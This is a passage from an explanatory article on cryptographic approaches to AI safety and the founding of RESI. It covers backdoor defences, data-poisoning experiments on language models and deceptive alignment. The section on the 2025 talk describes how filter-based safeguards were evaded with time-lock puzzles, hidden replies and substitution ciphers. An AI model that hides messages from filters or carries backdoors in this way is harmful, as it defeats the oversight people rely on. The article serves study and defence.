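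Real data rarely wraps around as numbers modulo 101 do. If the inputs are points in a bounded region, x + r may lie outside it, and its distribution depends on x, which the attacker may have chosen. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead pick two random points on a line through x, so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. They fit a straight line to the model's answers at those two points, read off the line's value at x, repeat this several times and take the median.

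For n features, the result is within δ of the right value if the model's answers on most inputs are within δ/(20n). With 100 features, this guarantee requires the model to be 2,000 times more precise than the final answer. In return, the user needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with n, whereas training a new linear model would require a number of examples at least proportional to n. If the noise in the true data is harmless, a refined method loses less precision and guarantees that no attacker can systematically push the answer for a chosen input up or down, but it needs some labelled data.

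Their similar method for polynomials uses more points on the line. Its loss of precision grows quickly with the degree d, roughly as (nd²)^d.

Another method works for Fourier-heavy functions and produces a whole clean model instead of one answer at a time. Any function of n yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of "yes" inputs in some group is odd or even. The function is Fourier-heavy if none of its nonzero weights is very small. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs. The user finds the important parities by querying the suspect model, then measures their weights again using labelled data. Any sufficiently accurate suspect model leads to essentially the same clean model, so the developer's choice among such models has no effect. With the suspect model's help, learning decision trees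 of depth log n takes polynomial time, whereas researchers conjecture that learning them from random examples alone takes longer.

In this approach, security means that the output is essentially what a clean model defined independently of the developer would give. The user has to make assumptions about the data but not about the developer's honesty. A few random samples are enough to check that the model is accurate on average.

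The proofs require the true answers to be close to a function of one of these three kinds and the inputs to be uniformly distributed. These are strong assumptions, and photographs and text do not satisfy them. The authors call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work for real models in future.

The method has an advantage over adding noise, which produces only copies close to the original input. An attacker who targets one input can corrupt its whole neighbourhood with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy. The new method uses random points spread over all the data, where the model has to be right most of the time.

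### When defence is possible

At about the same time, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, looked for a general rule about which models a user can defend. Their paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), described the problem as a game. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from some class. A trigger, an input on which the backdoored model must misbehave, is then chosen at random. The attacker picks a second, backdoored function from the class that differs from f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f and an ordinary random input, or the backdoored function and the trigger, and must determine which of the two pairs it has.

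This is easier for the defender than the 2022 problem, in which the defender has to judge a model without being given a suspicious input. It still requires restricting the attacker, because an undetectable backdoor would be too easy to insert if the attacker could choose the trigger.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost always if ε is small compared with 1/D, but not otherwise. D is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender takes many small random samples of the suspect model's answers, which mostly miss the corrupted inputs, and learns a function from each sample. The defender flags the input in question if most of these functions disagree with the model on it.

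This defence can be made efficient for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. But if one-way functions and program obfuscation exist, an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which can express any efficient computation.

Decision trees with uniformly random inputs are a much easier case. The defender follows the suspicious input down the tree and flags it if the path is unusually long. This works because a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a long path, and it takes no longer than running the model once.

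Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. They thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, but found it more plausible that a trained model would be hard to understand in a looser sense. They also acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect, since nothing in ordinary training corresponds to the random choice of trigger.

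### Backdoors planted through training data

Most research on backdoors in language models concerns a weaker attacker, who plants them by adding mislabeled examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such backdoors cannot be cryptographically protected if the attacker's secret rule for which inputs are triggers affects training only through the labels.

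The proof is short. If training on the poisoned data produces a model that follows the secret rule on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, training cannot install it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, was at least 512 modulo 1,024. The attacker trained each model on 10,000 triggers mixed with other data. The defender trained a copy of the same base model to recognise triggers, using equally many labelled examples.

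| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

*Accuracy in separating triggers from other inputs on new lists, averaged over three runs; 50% is chance.*

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models reached 82 to 87% accuracy on their training examples, so they had memorised many of them without finding the rule. The experiment shows that ordinary training fails on this rule. Learning the rule is closely related to LWE, but 16 numbers are far too few for cryptographic security, so a specialised algorithm might succeed.

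Kaneko also repeated the comparison with three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers. The attacker's average accuracy ranged from 79 to 90% and the defender's from 80 to 88%.

In these tests, the defender started with correctly labelled triggers, which may be hard to get in practice. In another experiment, a trigger was any text that contained every string in a secret set of up to ten. Kaneko used an existing search method to find likely triggers from the backdoored model alone. This worked well for one or two strings, but with ten, most runs did not reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

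Kaneko planted all of these backdoors, and the theorems concern what a dishonest trainer could do. None of these researchers searched deployed models for backdoors, so their results don't show how common backdoors are.

Kaneko's theorem is compatible with the 2022 result because the attackers and defenders differ. The firm in the bank example modifies the model directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training, so it does not have to insert its secret through the labels. Kaneko's defender has examples of triggers and reconstructs the rule behind them, while the bank has no examples and wants to know whether a backdoor exists. Kaneko's result is therefore most useful to a company that trains its own models on outside data, and offers little to one that buys a finished model from a developer it does not trust.

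## His public case for cryptographic methods in AI safety

Vaikuntanathan thinks cryptographers can help with much more in AI than backdoors. "It reminds me of the 1950s and 1960s in cryptography," he said of machine learning in Quanta Magazine's 2023 article *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. Cryptographers were then starting to build systems that worked, but they had no comprehensive theory.

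### The 2025 talk

In *Cryptography and AI*, a talk at the 2025 Theory of Cryptography Conference, Vaikuntanathan listed five problems. Models give false answers, attackers may be able to manipulate them undetectably, and they use enormous amounts of computing power. They may also fail on data unlike their training data, and their goals may differ from ours. He argued that "Cryptography and Cryptographers have a Role to Play", because cryptographers know how to write definitions, think like an adversary, prove things by reduction and turn hard problems into useful tools. He added that they would have to adapt, because they put theory first and prepare for the worst, while machine learning researchers are empirical, optimistic and pragmatic.

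His first example was embeddings. An embedding network turns a picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. Apple's NeuralHash (2021) used such lists to compare pictures on a phone with a database. An attacker could slightly alter a picture from the database so that its list no longer matches, or frame someone with an unrelated picture whose list does match.

Vaikuntanathan proposes letting the network produce a long list and then compressing it with a cryptographic step that roughly preserves distances, even against an attacker who knows exactly how the step works. The usual way to compress a list is to multiply it by a random matrix, but an attacker who knows the matrix can defeat this. For example, if the multiplication turns a pair (x, y) into the number 3.7x + 1.3y, adding 1.3 to x and subtracting 3.7 from y leaves the result unchanged, so very different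 pairs can give the same result. If x and y can only be −1, 0 or 1, the attacker cannot make that change, and any two different pairs give results at least 1.1 apart.

With long lists, near-collisions exist even among whole numbers. Vaikuntanathan, Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa conjecture that no efficient algorithm can find very close ones. If they are right, compressing n whole numbers between −b and b to m numbers lets an attacker stretch one distance relative to another by a factor of at most about bn/m. The usual assumptions, including those about lattices, are not enough to prove this, and Vaikuntanathan asked the audience whether they could break the conjecture. The cryptographic step also cannot repair a network that gives two unrelated pictures the same long list, because they will then have the same short list.

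He presented the method for removing the effect of backdoors without finding them, which requires the true answers to have a simple mathematical structure. He asked whether language models might have a suitable structure. Noah Golowich, Allen Liu and Abhishek Shetty had found that a model's response to one prompt can be generated by combining its outputs on unrelated, even nonsensical, prompts. In an abstract for an MIT reading group that Vaikuntanathan co-organises, Golowich notes that this might also help people get around a model's safeguards.

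The part on alignment, the problem of matching a model's goals to people's, drew on other researchers' work. A common safeguard is a filter, a separate program that blocks harmful requests and answers. Goldwasser, Greg Gluch and three colleagues showed in 2025 how to get past filters that have less computing power than the model. The attacker puts the request inside a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can solve, but only after a set amount of computation. The filter has to pass or block the request before it can solve the puzzle, while the model has enough time to solve it and reply. The model hides its reply in harmless-looking text, which passes the output filter. Another team got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini and DeepSeek with a simple substitution cipher. Vaikuntanathan pointed out that these were all attacks, and that "we still do not have definition(s) of alignment".

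He ended with reducing computation. Multiplying a vector by an n × n matrix normally takes n² multiplications, and neural networks do this constantly. Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, and in separate work Mark Braverman and Newman, constructed matrices that look random but have a secret shortcut for multiplying by them. One ingredient is the product of a tall, thin matrix with k columns and a short, wide one with k rows. If n = 1,000 and k = 10, multiplying by the two in turn takes 20,000 multiplications instead of a million. Such a product is easy to distinguish from a random matrix, but some combinations of matrices that allow fast multiplication are hard to distinguish, under a hardness assumption related to LWE.

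An algorithm that uses a random matrix can therefore use one with a shortcut instead. Its results cannot become noticeably worse, because the difference would reveal which matrix it was using. However, the weights of a trained network are not random. Neural networks also use real numbers, and the version for real numbers depends on an unproven conjecture about random rotations.

### The MIT course

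Vaikuntanathan and Goldwasser taught their course on cryptography and machine learning from February to May 2026. According to the course description, cryptography "offers a playbook for building trust on untrusted platforms" (MIT, *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, 2026). The course covered watermarking (hidden patterns that identify AI-generated content), verification, robustness and alignment, and privacy. Two of its 26 lectures were on alignment.

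The opening lecture, *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2026), applies the usual cryptographic sequence of definition, assumption and proof to machine learning. Sometimes the proof shows that no solution exists. In that case, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan suggest weakening the definition, weakening the adversary, or finding a new kind of assumption.

They apply the cryptographic playbook to verifying a model's answers. A model may be 99% accurate on a medical benchmark, but a patient wants to know whether their own diagnosis is correct. A "self-proving" model gives an answer and then has to prove to a small verification program that the answer is right. The verifier rejects wrong answers with high probability on every input, even if the model is malicious. The model only has to prove its correct answers on most inputs. Developers can train it on successful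 proofs or reward it whenever the verifier accepts.

Users then have to trust only the verifier, which is much simpler than the model. But writing a verifier requires a precise definition of a correct answer. Such a definition is straightforward for many mathematical problems and much harder for a diagnosis. In the lecture, Vaikuntanathan acknowledges that the meaning of correctness may change from field to field.

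Fully homomorphic encryption could in principle protect privacy by letting a company train a model on data it cannot read, but Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan describe doing this for large language models as a scaling challenge.

Adam Tauman Kalai gave a guest lecture on hallucinations, the false but plausible statements that language models produce. He and three colleagues had argued in a paper that benchmarks encourage hallucinations. If a test gives no credit for "I don't know", a model scores better by guessing. Kalai was then at OpenAI, and within six months he, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan had founded an institute.

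### The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence

The three announced the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), an independent nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on August 24, 2026. Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start it. RESI wants to make superintelligence "safe by design", meaning that designers specify safety properties in advance and achieve them with mechanisms whose guarantees can be analysed before deployment. It hopes for breakthroughs comparable to public-key encryption or digital signatures.

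RESI's planned work includes defining safety goals, proving what is and is not achievable, and running demonstrations in real systems. It also wants to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine several safe components into a larger system. It says technical success will also require influencing policy, regulation and enforcement, but its published plans do not propose a specific law.

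In September 2026 RESI had not yet chosen the topics or leaders of its working groups. Possible topics were verification and delegation, modular architectures, incentives and strategic behaviour, cryptographic mechanisms, and legal mechanisms for superintelligence. The institute plans to bring in researchers from mathematics, economics and law, and to host regular visitors who keep it in touch with the leading AI companies. It intends to share ideas early instead of competing to publish first. It also plans to use AI agents to suggest ideas, test definitions, and write and check proofs.

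Little is public about the institute's funding. A donation page, *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*, lists the Edward Charles Foundation as the institute's host and Nick Fitz and Adrien Ecoffet as its two individual donors, but gives no budget.

Other researchers are making similar attempts. The Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman launched the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which aims to quantify the risks of AI (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). Resolution, another new nonprofit, combines theoretical and experimental projects and is investing heavily in automating them. It acknowledges that all the projects could fail.

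### The argument from the history of cryptography

RESI begins by arguing that tests can reveal failures, but passing them does not prove that no serious kind of failure remains. The backdoor theorems strongly support this for flaws that a developer has hidden on purpose. They are weaker evidence about accidental flaws, which nobody has disguised, although in both cases there are too many possible inputs to test them all.

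Early encryption schemes were ad hoc, and people kept breaking and patching them. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined security precisely and invented schemes that met the definitions under explicit assumptions. RESI says that these inventions have withstood decades of attack and enormous increases in computing power. It compares this change to one in aviation, where engineers flew, crashed and fixed their aircraft until they could model phenomena such as turbulence.

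This history is broadly right but somewhat flattering. A proof guarantees security only if its assumptions hold. A large quantum computer would break RSA, and an AI model has already found a serious weakness in the signature scheme HAWK. Systems can also fail in ways that the security definition leaves out. In their course, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan warn that trusted hardware may leak secrets through side channels, such as the time a computation takes.

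RESI's answer is to state its assumptions openly and test promising designs in real systems. Stating the assumptions shows outsiders what to attack, which is an advantage over a safeguard that merely seems to work. HAWK's designers withdrew it before anyone deployed it. But cryptographers can study a problem such as factoring for decades, whereas an assumption about an AI system may concern its training data or its behaviour in situations nobody has seen.

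"Consensus sampling", a method by Kalai, Zamir and a co-author, shows what such an assumption can look like. It combines several models and gives no answer when they agree too little. Someone with five models who believes at least three are safe can get a risk comparable to the average of the safest three, without knowing which they are. According to the abstract on the MIT reading group's page, the safe models must overlap in the answers they give, the method offers no protection if all the models are unsafe, and risk may build up over repeated use. If all five models come from similar training, they could easily share the same flaw.

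RESI concludes that AI safety can follow cryptography's example, but someone must first define safety. When Goldwasser was told that alignment means matching AI to human values, she said "I don't even know what that means", according to *Slipping past security targets* (2025). She and Vaikuntanathan raised the related problem in their course that any formal version of "doing what humans want" has to remain stable when a powerful system optimises for it.

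RESI replies that researchers can refine their definitions while they design systems. Sometimes they find the right concept only by inventing a protocol, and when they prove that a goal is out of reach, they may learn that they should pose the problem differently. Cryptography offers some support for this. The standard definition of secure encryption is not meant to capture everything people mean by privacy. For example, it covers the content of a message but not the fact that two people are in contact. Consensus sampling also avoids defining harm, since it uses only the probabilities that the models assign to their answers.

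RESI offers a good approach to narrow properties, but it has not yet shown that combining them would make a superintelligence safe. A system could keep data private, prove its mathematical answers and still pursue goals its developers never intended. Modular designs might help by limiting what each part can do, but someone would still have to decide which limits are enough.

Even a good definition could come too late. Resolution warns that superintelligence may arrive in the next few years and that it is unclear whether alignment research will be ready. According to Tom Reed's account of a podcast interview, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks governments should already have slowed the race towards superintelligence.

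Vaikuntanathan gives no forecast of his own in the talk. His slides link to both AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, and the "stochastic parrot", the view that language models only recombine text without understanding it. In the slides, he does not choose between them, estimate the risk of catastrophe, or take a position on regulation. RESI's statements are more urgent and describe a "limited window" in which people are still settling the basic architecture of superintelligence and the norms around it, but those statements are the institute's, not his alone.

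RESI says its approach "has to be" fast enough. It argues that a field can move quickly once the right people work on the right questions, that AI tools will speed up the work, and that partial results can improve current systems along the way. The last point is the most convincing, because the theorem on filters already gives developers a reason not to rely on filters much weaker than the model. AI tools may well help, since Claude models have already produced new results on lattices, which Vaikuntanathan helped to assess.

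But the history of cryptography suggests that progress may be slow. RSA dates from the 1970s, and Goldwasser and two colleagues published the first digital signature scheme with a fully rigorous guarantee only in 1988. Homomorphic encryption took three decades to go from proposal to plausible scheme, and longer to become practical. AI companies would also have to adopt whatever RESI invents. The institute expects them to do so if its designs reduce the risk of a release without making the model less useful. Encrypted computation has not yet met that standard for large language models.
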